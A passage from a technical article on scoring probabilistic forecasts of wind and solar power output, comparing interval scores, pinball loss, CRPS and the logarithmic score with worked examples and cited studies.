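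The hedging forecaster scores exactly 1 whenever the interval is [0, 1]. When it is the point 0.5, the width is zero, but the outcome is on average 0.375 away, which costs 20 × 0.375 = 7.5. The expected score is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 1.65

This forecaster would do better to issue [0, 1] every time, for a score of 1.

The interval score also corrects the ranking in the example with settled and unsettled days, where all three forecasters had 90% coverage overall:

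| Forecaster | Mean width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 32.9 MW | 41.3 |
| Width-minimising | 31.3 MW | 42.9 |
| Fixed | 38.4 MW | 52.7 |

On unsettled days, the width-minimising forecaster leaves an 8% chance of an output above the interval. Extending the upper end by 1 MW would add 1 to the score for width but reduce the expected penalty by about 20 × 0.08 = 1.6. On settled days the chance is only 2%, so shortening the interval would improve the expected score. The score is calculated for each hour and then summed, so an interval that is too wide on a settled day doesn't offset one that is too narrow on an unsettled day.

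Gneiting and Raftery found the same pattern in a simulated time series whose uncertainty depended on its latest value. They issued 100,000 intervals of each of three kinds, all with close to 95% coverage, and the scores given here have their sign changed so that lower is better. Intervals built to minimise average width had a mean width of 3.79 and a mean score of 10.64. The true central intervals were wider, at 4.00, but scored better, at 9.55. Intervals from the long-run distribution had a mean width of 5.45 and a mean score of 16.09. The intervals built to minimise average width shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest.

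On real data too, a forecast can have better coverage and narrower intervals but a worse interval score. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, compared eight methods for predicting how many comments a Facebook post would receive, using 8,190 test cases. One neural network's 90% intervals contained 90% of outcomes and had a mean width of 1.11. Another's contained 89% and had a mean width of 1.57. The first network's interval score was worse, at 6.17 against 4.34, so its misses must have been much farther from its intervals.

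However, the scores of the adaptive and width-minimising forecasters differ by only about 4%. A single miss can make the score jump, so a short test could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

### Equal-tailed and shortest intervals

The interval score applies to central (equal-tailed) intervals. When output is skewed, these are not the shortest intervals with the required coverage. *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) quotes the complaint that this often makes central intervals for renewable power unnecessarily wide.

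Suppose a 100 MW farm expects a calm day, and the density of its output is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. The shortest interval then starts at zero, because moving the lower end up would discard the likeliest outputs. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues use a distribution of this shape, called Beta(1, 10), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018). Scaled to this farm, it has a mean of 9 MW and gives these 75% intervals:

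| Interval | Range | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 1.3 to 18.8 MW | 17.4 MW | 75% | 25.5 |
| Shortest | 0 to 12.9 MW | 12.9 MW | 75% | 28.8 |
| Equal-tailed, with both ends too high | 2.3 to 21.4 MW | 19.0 MW | 70% | 26.2 |

The shortest interval is a quarter narrower than the equal-tailed one and has exactly the right coverage, but it scores worst, behind even an interval that is both wider and miscalibrated. The score is working as designed, since 12.9 MW is a poor forecast of the 87.5% quantile. But a forecaster aiming for the shortest interval was not trying to predict that quantile.

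Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2022) run into this conflict in *Optimal Adaptive Prediction Intervals for Electricity Load Forecasting in Distribution Systems*. They want narrower intervals for skewed distributions of electricity demand, including demand net of local renewable output. A learning algorithm guided by the Winkler score chooses how much probability to leave on each side. With the usual equal penalties and accurate quantile forecasts, that score would steer the algorithm back to equal tails. Any improvement over central intervals would then have to come from compensating for errors in the quantile forecasts, or from chance, not from a better choice of tails.

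The obvious remedy would be a proper score for shortest intervals, but Brehmer and Gneiting proved that none exists for broad classes of distributions. An example they take from Frongillo and Kash shows why. In megawatts, consider two kinds of day:

- on an A day, 90% of the probability is spread evenly over 0 to 10 MW and the rest evenly over 20 to 50 MW, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 10 MW;
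- on a B day, 90% is spread evenly over 0 to 20 MW and the rest again over 20 to 50 MW, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 20 MW.

Now suppose the forecaster is almost sure of an A day but gives a B day a 1% chance. The interval from 0 to 10 MW contains only 89.55% of the probability, so the shortest valid interval becomes 0 to 20 MW. The same happens for any chance of a B day above zero, however small, so a strictly proper score would have to give 0 to 20 MW the better expected score in every such case. But an expected score is an average over the two kinds of day, and on A days 0 to 10 MW must score strictly better. If B days are rare enough, 0 to 10 MW also scores better on average, so no score can meet both requirements.

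The proof applies only to classes of distributions that include some with gaps or some discrete ones, such as distributions of counts. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether a suitable score exists for mixtures of bell curves, which have no gaps. If every distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval and the central one are the same, so the interval score works for both. Wind power distributions are unlikely to meet this condition because they have spikes and, near the shutdown speed, two clusters of outcomes.

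Scoring is easy if the user fixes the width at, say, 20 MW and asks for the interval of that width most likely to contain the output. Counting hits is then a strictly proper score, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that it is essentially the only one. Coverage alone is therefore a sound way to compare forecasters when they must all use the same width.

Another practical drawback of shortest intervals is that they are harder to convert from wind speed to power. A forecaster can convert the 5% and 95% quantiles of wind speed into the same quantiles of power using the rising part of the power curve. But the shortest interval for wind speed does not generally convert into the shortest interval for power, because the curve stretches some parts of the range more than others.

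### Intervals with unknown quantiles

Askanazi and colleagues start from a common problem for evaluators. A researcher must decide which of two long series of intervals labelled 90% is better, without knowing which quantiles the forecasters had in mind. One forecaster may have left 5% of the probability on each side of the interval, and the other 2% below and 8% above.

If both series are well calibrated, with hits that are independent and occur at the stated rate, the common advice is to prefer the shorter intervals. In practice at least one series usually has the wrong coverage, and the researcher must then trade coverage against width. Askanazi and colleagues ask for a loss function that weighs the two sensibly, is lowest on average for the shortest well-calibrated interval, and doesn't require the researcher to know the true distribution or the forecasters' quantiles.

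None of the candidates they examined does all of this in general. The interval score fails because it prefers equal tails, as in the calm-day example. Another candidate charges a price λ for each megawatt of width and gives a reward of 1 for each hit:

loss = λ(u − l) − 1{l ≤ y ≤ u}

With a penalty of 0.02 per MW of width, a correct 90% interval has an expected loss of 0.02 times its width, minus 0.9. A single point has no width and almost never equals the observed value, so its expected loss is zero. The point therefore scores better whenever the correct interval is wider than 45 MW. Statisticians call this Casella's paradox.

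Lowering the penalty on width avoids the paradox, but the right penalty still depends on the weather. For the settled and unsettled days above, a penalty of about 0.0206 per megawatt makes the 90% interval optimal on settled days, but an interval with only 52% coverage optimal on unsettled days. To set the right penalty for each day, the researcher would need to know the true distribution, and would then have little need for the forecasts.

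Askanazi and colleagues conclude that the problem may be unsolvable and that forecasters might do better to replace intervals with full distributions, which have well-known proper scores. Brehmer and Gneiting confirm that the problem is unsolvable for shortest intervals, but instead of abandoning intervals they recommend equal-tailed ones, whose ends are quantiles at known levels. A user who asks for "the 5% and 95% quantiles" instead of "a 90% interval" gives every forecaster the same target, and the interval score is proper for that target.

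The quantiles need not be symmetric. Allen and colleagues give the version for any two levels τ₁ and τ₂:

score = (u − l) + (1/τ₁) × shortfall below l + (1/(1 − τ₂)) × excess above u

For the 2% and 92% quantiles, each megawatt by which the output falls below the interval adds 50 to the score, and each megawatt above it adds 12.5. A user interested only in the upper limit on calm days can ask for the 90% quantile alone and score it with pinball loss. The interval from zero to that quantile is the shortest 90% interval when the density falls steadily as power rises from zero. On a windy day the shortest interval may end at full capacity, so no fixed pair of levels gives the shortest interval in all weather. *A Contextual Bandit Approach for Value-oriented Prediction Interval Forecasting* (2022) lets the levels for wind power vary with conditions. An evaluator can still score the two quantiles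 of such intervals if the forecaster discloses their levels each time, but two forecasters who choose different levels are predicting different quantities.

Naming the quantiles is better for most users of wind and solar forecasts. The interval is somewhat wider than the shortest one, but it gives an operator the risk at each end. On the calm day, output never falls below the shortest interval and lands above it 25% of the time, which an operator can't tell from the label "75%".

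The objection still applies to comparisons of existing methods. LUBE networks are trained on coverage and width, with no requirement for how misses are split between the tails, whereas quantile regression targets two stated quantiles. If an evaluator then ranks them by the interval score, the LUBE intervals may lose partly because their makers didn't know that equal tails would count. The score still shows which intervals are better forecasts of the 5% and 95% quantiles. To compare the methods themselves, an evaluator would have to announce those quantiles before anyone trains a model.

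## Whether a good score guarantees calibration

Even when all forecasters aim for the same two quantiles, the one with the best interval score may have the wrong coverage. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, issue 90% intervals for the same hours at a 100 MW wind farm. Both make unbiased point forecasts, with errors that follow a bell curve. B has all of A's information plus an extra weather model, so B's errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW, compared with 10.5 MW for A's. A knows the standard deviation of its errors and extends its intervals 17.3 MW either side of the point forecast. B underestimates its own as 8.75 MW and extends its intervals only 14.4 MW either side.

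For an interval that reaches z standard deviations (σ) either side of the point forecast,

expected interval score = 2σ [z + (2/α)(φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z)))]

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard bell curve. This gives:

| Forecaster | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 MW | 90% | 34.5 MW | 43.3 |
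| B | 10 MW | 85% | 28.8 MW | 42.2 |
| B, widened by 14% | 10 MW | 90% | 32.9 MW | 41.3 |

B has the better score, although A has the better coverage. This is consistent with the definition of a proper score, which guarantees only that no forecast beats the true distribution on average. Neither forecaster issues that distribution. Given what B knows, output follows a bell curve centred on B's point forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. B's interval has the right centre but is too narrow, while A's is about the right width but its centre is typically 3.2 MW off (√(10.5² − 10²)). Propriety doesn't determine which of two imperfect forecasts scores better, and here A's error worsens the score more than B's does.

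A's interval is the best possible given the information A uses, so changing its width can't improve its score. Widening B's interval does improve B's score, and the widened interval is narrower than A's, with better coverage and a better score. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who can correct the intervals. An operator who has to use them as issued might still prefer A, because output falls below B's lower end in 7.5% of hours instead of the stated 5%.

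### What a coverage error costs

The interval score changes little when the ends of the interval are slightly wrong. For B's point forecasts, the cost of each coverage error is:

| Coverage of 90% intervals | Width | Expected interval score | Increase over the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.2 MW | 43.0 | 4.2% |
| 90% | 32.9 MW | 41.3 | 0 |
| 88% | 31.1 MW | 41.4 | 0.4% |
| 85% | 28.8 MW | 42.2 | 2.4% |
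| 80% | 25.6 MW | 44.6 | 8.0% |
| 70% | 20.7 MW | 51.8 | 26% |

Small errors in the ends of an interval barely affect the score because the slope of the expected pinball loss, F(q) − τ, is zero at the true quantile. Moving an end by a small distance d from there adds about ½ f(q) d² to its loss, so large errors matter much more than small ones. Errors in the point forecast have a more direct effect. If the intervals are calibrated, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of these errors, so errors that are 5% larger make the score 5% worse. B would stay ahead of A until B's coverage fell to about 82%. The CWC penalizes poor coverage much more heavily and would multiply B's width by 13.

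Coverage also reveals B's fault sooner than the score does. Over 1,000 independent hours, B's coverage would typically be about five standard errors below 90%, while the difference in mean score between B and the widened version would be only about 2.4 standard errors. An evaluator who wants to know whether intervals are calibrated should test calibration directly.

### Splitting a score into its parts

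A score decomposition separates what a forecaster loses through miscalibration from what they gain by telling one situation from another. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) defines the parts using two comparison forecasts. One is the recalibrated forecast, which replaces each forecast value with the correct one for the hours when the forecaster issued that value. The other is a constant forecast, the best single value for all hours. Then:

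- miscalibration (MCB) = original score − recalibrated score
- discrimination (DSC) = constant forecast's score − recalibrated score
- uncertainty (UNC) = constant forecast's score

and so

mean score = MCB − DSC + UNC

Uncertainty is the same for every forecaster tested on the same hours. If the farm's output followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 MW over the long run, the best constant interval would score 82.5, and the two forecasters would compare as follows:

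| Forecaster | Mean score | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.3 | 0 | 39.2 | 82.5 |
| B | 42.2 | 1.0 | 41.3 | 82.5 |

B loses 1.0 through miscalibration but gains 2.1 more than A through discrimination.

With real data, the evaluator has to estimate the recalibrated forecast. Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Model Diagnostics and Forecast Evaluation for Quantiles*, distinguish unconditional calibration of a quantile, which is a matter of coverage over all hours, from the stricter conditional kind. The miscalibration term measures the conditional kind. The usual estimate comes from isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher forecast should never lead to a lower recalibrated value:

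- sort the hours by the forecast quantile and group those with the same forecast;
- calculate the quantile of the outcomes in each group;
- wherever a group with a higher forecast has a lower outcome quantile than its neighbour, merge the two and recalculate, until none are out of order.

Suppose a forecaster issues a 75% quantile for ten hours. In five hours the forecast is 20 MW and the outputs are 4, 10, 16, 28 and 32 MW. In the other five it is 60 MW and the outputs are 20, 30, 38, 48 and 70 MW. Seven of the ten outputs are below the forecast, as close to 75% as ten hours allow, along with eight. But the 75% quantiles of the two groups are 28 and 48 MW, so the forecast was too low in the first group and too high in the second. The groups are already in order, so there is nothing to merge. The best constant forecast is 38 MW. The mean pinball losses are:

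| Forecast | Values | Mean pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 and 60 MW | 5.6 |
| Recalibrated | 28 and 48 MW | 4.7 |
| Constant | 38 MW | 6.3 |

Miscalibration is 5.6 − 4.7 = 0.9, discrimination is 6.3 − 4.7 = 1.6 and uncertainty is 6.3. For a central interval, the evaluator can calculate these three terms for each end, add the matching terms and multiply each sum by 2/α. Allen and colleagues instead decompose the interval score directly, using a form of isotonic regression that estimates whole distributions.

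The estimated miscalibration is never negative, and the evaluator fits the recalibrated values to the same outcomes used to score them. Even a perfect forecaster will therefore usually seem somewhat miscalibrated, and in a test of ten hours the 0.9 could easily be due to chance. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line because isotonic regression is prone to overfitting. However, a straight line can miss faults that isotonic regression would find, such as a forecast that is right at both extremes but too high in between. They also derive tests of whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or discrimination.

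Their example from finance shows how far calibration and score can diverge. They compared forecasts of the 1% quantile of daily returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to 2022:

| Model | Mean pinball loss | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, which uses prices within the day | 4.018 | 0.270 | 1.831 | 5.579 |
| GARCH, a standard volatility model | 4.089 | 0.148 | 1.638 | 5.579 |
| Quantile of the previous 250 trading days | 5.114 | 0.077 | 0.543 | 5.579 |

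The lower a model's loss, the greater its miscalibration. The first two models' losses did not differ significantly, but both were significantly lower than the third's. Yet a calibration test rejected the first two models and not the third, which is little more than a slowly updated climatology. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on such tests could label the best forecasts invalid.

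Solar forecasts can show the same pattern. In *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, Gneiting and colleagues compared four methods for day-ahead irradiance at seven American stations. One neural network, DRN, always issues a truncated bell curve. Its intervals were the narrowest at every station, and their coverage was too low at all but one. Another network, BQN, can issue distributions of any shape. The benchmark, CSD-IDR, uses only the irradiance expected under a clear sky. At Bondville, Illinois, the methods' 83.3% intervals gave these results, where the interval score is 12 times the sum of the two published pinball losses:

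| Method | Mean width (W/m²) | Pinball loss, lower end | Pinball loss, upper end | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSD-IDR | 388 | 23.9 | 13.5 | 449 |
| Analogue ensemble | 272 | 19.9 | 12.3 | 386 |
| DRN | 215 | 19.3 | 12.1 | 377 |
| BQN | 246 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 337 |

All the methods except DRN had nearly flat PIT histograms, yet DRN scored better than two of them. Its lead over the analogue ensemble was small, and by the same calculation the ensemble scored better at Sioux Falls. BQN, which was well calibrated and informative, scored best at every station. Good calibration and a good score often go together, but a miscalibrated forecast can still score well, as the biased runner-up in the 2024 contest did.

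The decomposition also shows which calibration faults matter. The benchmark's 8.33% quantile was poorly calibrated between about 300 and 700 W/m², but it was rarely that high, so the benchmark's miscalibration term was very small. DRN's faults were in ranges that it forecast often, and its miscalibration term was much larger.

### The dispute over pinball loss

*Beyond Pinball Loss* (Chung, Char and colleagues, 2020) argues that pinball loss strikes an arbitrary balance between calibration and sharpness, and that flexible models trained on it can become too sharp. The paper supports this with a proof that, for any finite dataset and any model whose quantiles have exactly the right share of outcomes below them, there is another model with a lower pinball loss on the same data but worse calibration.

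The proof changes the forecast for a single case. If the 5% quantile is 20 MW in an hour when output was 30 MW, the loss is 0.5. The proof raises that hour's forecast to 30.26 MW, which reduces the loss to 0.25 but leaves one outcome too many below the quantile. Raising the forecast to 29.9 MW instead would reduce the loss to 0.005 without affecting calibration. The theorem shows that a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, but not that minimising the loss makes calibration worse. Both changes also require knowing the output in advance, which is possible when fitting a model to training data but not when forecasting new data, so the theorem doesn't conflict with propriety.

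Their experiments are stronger evidence. In one, they added noise of a known size to artificial data and trained a neural network on pinball loss. As training continued, the loss on separate test data kept falling, but calibration on the same data got worse, and the intervals ended up narrower than the noise justified. Standard methods of preventing overfitting did not solve the problem. They improved calibration on three of eight benchmark datasets and worsened it on the other five.

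Chung and colleagues propose a loss with two terms, one for calibration and one for width. The calibration term uses the share of outcomes below each quantile over the whole dataset, and moves the quantile up if the share is too low and down if it is too high. The width term penalises width only when coverage exceeds the nominal level. The user sets the weight of each term.

This loss may help in training, but it is a poor measure for comparing finished forecasts, because any forecast with the right coverage at every level, including climatology, A and the widened B, has a loss of zero. Chung and colleagues recognise that training on the calibration term alone may produce climatology. Partly for this reason, they also train on groups of similar cases, so that errors in one group can't offset errors in another.

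They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, the average gap between each quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes below it. The network trained on their loss had a smaller error than one trained on pinball loss on seven of the eight datasets and tied on the other. Grouping doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained on their loss still had the smaller error on seven datasets both when the two networks used grouping and when neither did. Some of these gaps were within the margin of error, though.

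The test scores were less consistent. The pinball-trained network had the lower pinball loss on all eight datasets, but the other network had the better interval score on seven. Although both scores are proper, the interval score multiplies each pinball loss by 2/α, which gives more weight to the extreme quantiles, where overconfidence is heavily penalised. A proper score's penalty for overconfidence therefore depends on which quantiles it emphasises, and a user can choose that emphasis to suit the decision.

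Pinball loss did not generally favour miscalibrated forecasts in these tests. A third method, which estimates quantiles from neighbouring cases, had the smallest calibration error on seven datasets. It also had the lowest pinball loss on six of those seven and on one other dataset.

### A test on electricity prices

Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026), in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, tried the new loss on hourly European prices. A neural network used the previous 168 hours to make several point forecasts for each of the next 24. A second stage turned these into quantiles and was trained on either pinball loss or the new loss. In a separate experiment, they trained a normalising flow, a network that produces a whole distribution, on three different proper scores. In the results, CRPS is a proper score for a whole distribution, based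 on the pinball losses of all its quantiles, and lower is better in both columns:

| Model | Training loss | CRPS | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Pinball loss | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Two-stage | New loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |
| Two-stage | New loss with grouping | 21.74 | 0.274 |
| Normalising flow | Log score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| Normalising flow | CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Normalising flow | Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

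Lettner and colleagues conclude that proper scores often fail to ensure calibration and frequently favour sharpness over reliability. The first claim has some support, since the pinball-trained model's quantiles were off by 10.7 percentage points on average, and the PIT histograms of both types of model showed clear bias or overconfidence.

The table gives little support to the second part. Pinball training produced better calibration and a better CRPS than the new loss designed for calibration. Within each type of model, the version with the best CRPS also had the smallest calibration error. The two rankings differ only across types. The two-stage model trained on the new loss produced sharp forecasts and had a better CRPS than any of the flows, but it had the worst calibration.

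But the second stages differed in more than their loss, so the comparison doesn't show that pinball loss is the better training objective. With pinball loss, Lettner and colleagues fitted a separate linear regression for each hour ahead and each quantile. With the new loss, they trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units for each hour ahead. They also fixed the weight between calibration and width at 0.5, whereas Chung and colleagues had tuned it for each dataset. The simpler regressions might have done better with any loss. Lettner and colleagues suggest that separate models may have been more flexible, or that seasonal shifts in prices may have undermined the new loss.

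A shift in prices between the training and test periods could also explain the poor calibration of the pinball-trained model. A quantile that was exactly right for last year's prices can be wrong for this year's, whatever loss the forecaster used. To isolate the effect of the loss, an experimenter would have to train the same network with each loss, tune both versions equally well and test them on the same later period.

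### Training with a score and evaluating with it

Much of the dispute comes from using one formula for different purposes. *CLEAR* (2025), a paper on prediction intervals, uses pinball loss to train models, to tune a parameter of its intervals, and to evaluate the results on test data. During training and tuning, an algorithm can lower the loss by fitting the noise in known outcomes, as in Lindgren's simulation, and the intervals are then too narrow for new data. During evaluation, the forecasts are fixed before they are scored.

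Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, point out that models trained on different strictly proper scores can learn different things from limited data, even though all such scores share the same optimum. They retrained two pre-trained models, TabPFN and TabICL, on various scores and found that the choice affected performance on every evaluation measure. Training on the score used for evaluation did not always give the best results. They recommend choosing the evaluation score to fit the user's decision and treating the training score as a setting to tune.

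On this view, Chung and colleagues' results give good reason to try other training losses, but not to stop comparing finished forecasts by pinball loss or the interval score. If their loss produces better quantiles, those quantiles will on average get better proper scores on new data.

A forecaster can also train on pinball loss and correct the calibration afterwards, as widening B's intervals did. Chung and colleagues tried this on a network trained on the interval score, using separate data to adjust its quantile levels. On all eight datasets, the calibration error fell and pinball loss fell or stayed the same. But calibration within the worst-calibrated of many random groups hardly improved on all but one dataset, and the coverage of central intervals tended to get worse. Such a correction has the same weakness as a single conformal margin for all hours.

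*Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026), a medical paper, reports models that had the lowest pinball loss on every group of patients and coverage close to nominal on all but one. It notes that neither result establishes calibration. Further checks traced the remaining errors in one version of the model to the extreme quantiles, which form the ends of a 90% or wider interval.

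## Scores for whole distributions and whole days

The interval score judges two quantiles of a forecast and ignores the rest of the distribution. To judge all of it, evaluators mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that output will be x or less. Once the output is known, the correct value is 1 if the output was x or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the squared difference between F(x) and that value, integrated over all power levels x.

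Suppose a forecast spreads probability evenly between 20 and 60 MW, and the farm produces 50 MW. Below 50 MW, the gap is F(x), which rises from 0 to 0.75. Above 50 MW, it is 1 − F(x), which falls from 0.25 to 0. The CRPS is 5.8 MW. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a point forecast of 40 MW would have scored 10 MW.

The same score is also an integral of pinball losses over all quantile levels from 0 to 1:

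CRPS = 2 ∫ (pinball loss of q(τ)) dτ

The two forms agree because they give the same contribution at every power level x. If x is below the output, it lies between the output and every quantile forecast lower than x, and each of those forecasts incurs a loss of τ per megawatt of its distance from the output. These are the quantiles with τ < F(x), and twice the integral of τ from 0 to F(x) is F(x)², the squared gap at x. Above the output, the same argument gives (1 − F(x))². Like the interval score, the CRPS is proper because it is built from pinball losses.

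For an ensemble, the CRPS is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) lists this ease of calculation as one reason the score is popular in weather and climate research.

### What a short list of quantiles leaves out

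Many forecasters issue only a list of quantiles, so evaluators approximate the integral with a weighted sum of pinball losses. The nine quantiles in the 2024 contest, from 10% to 90%, define a central 80% interval but no wider interval. Two entrants could submit the same nine values even if one thought output might fall to zero and the other thought it could fall at most 1 MW below the 10% quantile. They would get the same score, and nobody could calculate a 95% interval from either entry without assuming a shape for the tails.

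Even a complete list of quantiles gives the tails little weight. For a correct bell curve, the expected pinball loss of the 1% quantile is a fifteenth of the median's, and the quantiles below 5% and above 95% together contribute only 2% of the CRPS. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting* (De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) gives an example from day-ahead forecasts of French electricity demand, with the CRPS calculated from 99 percentiles. Letting the variance depend on the weather and the calendar improved the CRPS by just 1.2%, to 281 MW, but cut the pinball loss by 14% at the 1% quantile and by 11% at the 99% quantile. Anyone who needs a 98% interval should look at those two losses directly.

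### The logarithmic score

The main alternative uses the forecast density f at the outcome:

logarithmic score = −ln f(y)

A lower score is better. The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster spread the probability over outputs that didn't occur. If the forecast gave the actual output a density of zero, the score is infinite, and that single hour determines the result of the whole comparison. Buchweitz and colleagues cite both sides of an old argument about this infinite penalty. Supporters say it makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event, while critics object that forecasters have to invent tiny probabilities just to avoid it.

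Wind and solar power add a worse problem, because a forecast with a 20% chance of no output has a spike at zero, where no density exists. A forecaster could approximate the spike with a narrow peak, but the score depends on how narrow the peak is. Spreading the 20% over a thousandth of a megawatt gives a density of 200 per megawatt, while a millionth gives 200,000. The second version scores better by 6.9 in every hour without output, although it is no more informative in practice.

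An evaluator can close this loophole by scoring the spikes separately. If output is exactly zero, the score is −ln of the stated probability of zero, and the same goes for full capacity. In between, it is −ln f(y). This version is proper, but an ordinary density gets an infinite penalty as soon as output is zero, so every forecaster has to state the probability of each spike. *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed against analyses and observations* (Pinson and Hagedorn, 2012) shows one way to assign a probability to zero wind speed. It builds a climatology by placing a small bell curve around each past measurement and moving any part below zero to exactly zero. The CRPS needs no special treatment, because F jumps at a spike.

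### Two proper scores, two rankings

Suppose the output follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two forecasters both get the mean right, but one states half the true spread and the other double. With a stated spread of s,

expected CRPS = [√(2(s² + σ²)) − s] / √π

The table shows how much worse each forecaster scores than an ideal one:

| Stated spread | Coverage of 90% intervals | CRPS | Logarithmic score | Interval score at 90% |
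|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ/2 | 59% | +8% | +0.81 | +52% |
| 2σ | 99.9% | +16% | +0.32 | +60% |

The narrow forecast has a better CRPS and a slightly better interval score, but the wide one has a better logarithmic score. The interval score penalises both forecasts far more heavily than the CRPS does.

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS always penalizes doubling the spread exactly twice as much as halving it, whatever the shape of the distribution. A forecast's expected CRPS exceeds the ideal by ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, where F is the forecast distribution and G is the true one. Swapping F and G doesn't change this, so stating a spread of 20 MW when the truth is 10 MW gets the same penalty as stating 10 MW when the truth is 20 MW. Stating 10 MW when the truth is 20 MW gets twice the penalty of stating 5 MW when the truth is 10 MW, because both halve the spread and the CRPS, which is in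 megawatts, doubles when every quantity doubles.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast's extra penalty relative to the true distribution depends on the ratio of their two densities. A forecast with double the true spread has a density that is never less than half the true density, so its extra penalty in any hour is at most ln 2, or 0.69. A forecast with half the true spread has a density that falls much too quickly in the tails. Its extra penalty is 5.3 for an outcome two true standard deviations from the mean and 12.8 for an outcome three away. Buchweitz and colleagues find that the wide forecast also scores better than the narrow one for several other common distribution shapes, though the reverse is true for some.

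Both scores are strictly proper, so the true distribution still comes first. They differ only in how they weigh one mistake against another.

A forecaster who is unsure of the spread can get a better expected score by widening the forecast than by narrowing it. Suppose the forecaster thinks the true spread is equally likely to be half or double its usual value. Among bell curves centred on the mean, the best expected score comes from 1.15 times the usual spread under the CRPS and 1.46 times under the logarithmic score.

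The choice between the scores also affects how real forecasts rank. Buchweitz and colleagues rescored ten leading teams from the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of weekly deaths. On average, the four teams with the widest forecasts ranked two places higher by the logarithmic score than by the CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked 1.75 places lower. The 50 best entries in a retail sales contest showed a similar pattern. In both cases the teams had submitted quantiles, which Buchweitz and colleagues had to convert into densities. Some of the differences in rank may come from this conversion, since the logarithmic score depends heavily on the density that the conversion gives at the outcome.

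Landsgesell and colleagues found a related divide when they tested models for general tabular data. Scores based on densities agreed more closely with one another than with the CRPS and similar scores.

### Large plants, windy hours and extremes

Because the CRPS is in megawatts, the same relative mistake raises it ten times as much when the uncertainty is ten times as large. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, demonstrate this with two quantities whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1. A model that better predicts the more variable quantity will probably have the better average CRPS, even if it is much worse on the other. The same relative mistake changes the logarithmic score equally for both quantities.

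At a wind farm, the choice between CRPS and the logarithmic score can decide which forecaster ranks first. Suppose the true distributions are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 MW in the calm half of all hours and 20 MW in the windy half. Forecasters C and D both issue normal distributions with the correct means. C gets the standard deviation right in calm hours but overstates it by 50% in windy ones, while D doubles it in calm hours and gets it right in windy ones. The ideal forecast has an average CRPS of 6.2 MW. D scores 6.3 MW and C scores 6.5 MW, so D ranks first. C ranks first on the logarithmic score, at 0.06 above the ideal compared with 0.16 for D.

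Dividing by capacity stops large plants from dominating an average, but windy hours still count for more than calm ones. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS that largely removes both effects and is still proper. With the sign set so that lower is better,

scaled CRPS = A/B + ½ ln B

where A is the average distance from the forecast's possible values to the outcome, and B is the average distance between two of those values. The formula breaks down when the forecaster is certain. For a solar plant at night, a correct forecast of exactly zero makes B zero, so night hours have to be left out. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to the tails of distributions, for uses such as comparing forecasts of extreme rainfall at different places.

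Whether to remove the effect of scale depends on what the comparison is for. An operator who has to replace every missing megawatt has good reason to let large plants and windy hours dominate the score, but a researcher who wants to know which method works best at most plants does not. Bolin and Wallin give disease cases by county as an example where scale should count, because removing its effect would give too much weight to people in small counties.

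A user who cares mainly about extremes can add a weight to the CRPS:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Setting w(x) to 1 from 80 MW upwards and 0 below tests only the stated chances of very high output. Every hour still counts, so the score avoids the bias that comes from selecting hours by their outcome. For example, one forecaster might always give a 10% chance of output above 80 MW and an alarmist always 50%, each spreading that probability evenly up to 100 MW. When output reaches 100 MW, the first scores 18.1 and the alarmist 11.7. When it stays below 80 MW, the first scores 0.07 and the alarmist 1.67. If output is always either 100 MW or below 80 MW, the alarmist has the better average score only if the high outputs occur in more than 20% of hours.

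This weighted score is proper but not strictly proper, because errors that affect only the probabilities below 80 MW don't change it. An evaluator should therefore report it alongside the ordinary CRPS. The logarithmic score can't be weighted as simply, because multiplying it by a weight that depends on the outcome generally makes it improper.

### Why hourly intervals don't cover a day

All the scores so far are for forecasts of a single hour. Someone planning how to charge a battery, or when to start a slow power station, needs to know how output will change over the whole day. If hits and misses were independent from hour to hour, 24 calibrated hourly 90% intervals would all contain the actual output on only about 8% of days (0.9²⁴).

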